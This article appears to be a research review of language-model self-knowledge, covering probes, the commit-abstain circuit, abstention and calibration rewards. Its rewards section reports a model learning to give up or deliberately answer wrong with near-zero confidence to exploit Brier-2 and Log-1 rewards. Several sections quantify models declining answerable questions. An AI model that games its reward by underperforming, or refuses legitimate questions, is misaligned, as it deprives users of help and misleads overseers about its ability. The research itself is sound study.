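A low score for "Leipzig" as Niels Gade's birthplace could have several causes. The model may have some trace of the right answer, which makes "Leipzig" look wrong. The score may reflect that models usually get questions about the birthplaces of minor composers wrong. Or something in the model's internal state may mark this answer as a guess. Only the last is self-knowledge in a strict sense, and a good AUROC doesn't show which of them produced the scores.

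Kapoor and colleagues tested how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They kept the labels showing whether the model had been right, but replaced its answers in the training data with incorrect options. A classifier trained on this data could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a classifier trained on the original answers. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which represent text as a list of numbers without access to the answering model, also matched the probe. Much of the information a probe appears to get from a model's hidden states may therefore be available from the text alone.

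Kapoor and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on graded answers from Llama 2 7B, and it ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did itself. They conclude that these estimates are probably not specific to the model. But Mistral 7B is the stronger model, so it may judge the answers better because it knows more. The result shows that knowledge of the subject helps in judging answers, and it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the answering model's own state.

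Kadavath and colleagues had run a better-controlled comparison with two 12-billion-parameter models of about equal ability, A and B, trained on different text. They looked at TriviaQA questions that only one of the models got right:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's score was about six points higher on the questions it could answer. A score that measured only general difficulty would have moved in the same direction for both models, so P(IK) reflects something about the particular model, though not much. In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict A's results and B's results. The AUROC for predicting A's results was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's results, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A.

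These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Their Llama 2 model abstained worse after training on records of what other models got wrong, whereas the judges in these tests trained on records of the model they were judging. Whose answers people grade seems to matter much more than which model learns from the grades.

### Inside a model that answers when it should decline

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for what makes a model answer when it should abstain. They used questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed, along with answerable questions from the same sets.

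Before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score for every token it could write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that don't typically begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score among those that do. The result is called the commit-abstain margin. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

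The margin predicted whether a question was answerable with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. It was usually lower for these questions than for answerable ones, but not low enough to produce a refusal.

Every attention head and feed-forward layer in a model raises or lowers the margin. To find the parts that matter, the researchers scaled each one's output by a factor between 0 and 1, and adjusted all the factors together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the process twice, once while pushing every factor towards 1 and once towards 0. A part counted as important if its factor resisted the push, as about 5% did in the median model. The important parts that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining.

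The researchers then strengthened each group to see its effect. The table gives averages over the ten models, and the last column shows Zong and colleagues' discrimination measure applied to the two kinds of question.

| Setting | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6% | 32.0% | 0.38 |
| Abstaining parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% | 0.39 |
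| Answering parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% | 0.37 |

Strengthening either group reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, and left discrimination almost unchanged. Removing the abstaining parts made many models switch from declining to answering, but lowered AUROC by only 0.03. Removing the answering parts lowered it by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of parts at random. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of question therefore passes through the parts that push the model to answer.

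A small classifier used that information better than the model did. Nguyen and colleagues trained one on the contributions of the selected parts, using half of the questions. On the other half, the share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered also fell, to about 25%, so discrimination rose to roughly 0.63. On two other question sets, without retraining, decisions based on the classifier were better than those based on the margin by 6.9 points on average.

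Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not knowledge. That fits their data, but the classifier learned from labels, as a probe does, and may have learned which questions look unanswerable. Their best comparison method, which uses the full hidden states, had an average AUROC of 0.84, close to the classifier's 0.86. The study also covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. Semantic entropy, one of the better scores for detecting those wrong answers, did little better than chance here, so the two tasks probably rely on different signals.

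### Rewards that change the stated number

In reinforcement learning, the reward can change the confidence a model reports and how often it tries to answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for a model that outputs a confidence c with each answer. One of them, Brier-1, is the same as the averaged reward of Wu, Liu and colleagues.

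Brier-2 doubles the penalty for misplaced confidence. It pays 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a right answer and −2c² for a wrong one. A model that answers with probability p of being right, and honestly states c = p, then earns on average

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model then does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence near zero, which earns about zero. Log-1, a harsher logarithmic reward, raises this break-even point to about 0.65.

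Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on questions that come with documents, after removing two of the documents at random. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

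Under Brier-2 and Log-1, the model learned to give up, sometimes by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero with both rewards. Giving up reduced the number of right answers proportionally more on harder questions, which suggests that the model could predict to some extent which questions it was likely to miss.

The researchers also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse. Across several models and question sets, stated confidence generally moved in the direction the reward favoured. With most of these rewards, accuracy stayed near the level reached by rewarding correctness alone. However, the Brier-log hybrid cut accuracy on the easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Average confidence therefore depends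 partly on the reward, and confidence can match accuracy more closely without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Weighing the three explanations

The view that the model already has the information but prompts fail to draw it out has the most support on short factual questions. On TriviaQA, the untrained model's samples contained a far better signal than the confidence percentage it stated. Zhang and colleagues also found that a semantic-entropy filter on the original model picked out errors as well as TruthRL did. Two results count against this view. On questions that combine several facts, agreement among the model's samples was nearly useless until it was trained on graded answers, and good scores on open-ended questions required training the model's internal layers.

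A direct test would compare confidence scores trained without correctness labels to scores trained with them. Ni and colleagues came close to this. Their label-free score nearly matched the fully labeled one on TriviaQA but fell far short on 2WikiMultihopQA. They tried only one label-free target, though, and a fuller test would include others, such as P(True) with worked examples. If every such target failed on a set of questions where training with labels worked, it would be hard to argue that prompts were merely failing to draw out information the model had.

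The view that training supplies a new estimate, learned from labels, explains the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA. It also explains why a classifier can do fairly well with the model's real answers removed, and why Mistral 7B can learn to judge Llama 2 7B. It explains P(IK) less well, because that score rose when a relevant article appeared in the prompt and fell after an irrelevant hint, although training had included neither. The six-point difference between models A and B is also hard to explain if training taught only which questions are difficult.

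Teaching a model invented facts would separate these two explanations. A researcher could make two copies of one model, train each on a different half of a list of facts such as the birthplaces of fictional composers, and then ask both about the whole list. The questions would look alike, but each copy could answer only half of them. The confidence score would be trained beforehand on ordinary trivia and computed from the question alone. If it draws on what the model knows, it should be higher for the half that copy had learned. If it reflects only which kinds of question go wrong, it would be the same for both halves.

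Some results fit the third explanation, that training mainly changes how readily a model declines. Rewards moved stated confidence up and down, and a badly chosen reward trained a model to reply "Unknown". Strengthening the parts of a model involved in abstaining made it refuse more often, but no better at choosing which questions to refuse. Prompts can have a similar effect. Models abstained when given an extra option, whatever word labeled it. But greater readiness to decline cannot by itself raise AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, and AUROC rose in the studies by Kapoor, Ni and their colleagues. Those studies trained a separate score, however, rather than training the model to refuse. They show that training can produce a better ranking, but not that a model trained to say "I don't know" uses such a ranking.

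Researchers could check this with little compute for any model whose raw token scores are available, using the commit-abstain margin. They could move the cut-off on the untrained model's margin until that model declined as many questions as the trained one, then compare the two on discrimination. If they scored the same, training would have changed only the model's caution. If the trained model scored higher, training would have improved the choice of which questions to decline, and researchers could then use the tests with label-free scores and planted facts to find where the improvement came from.
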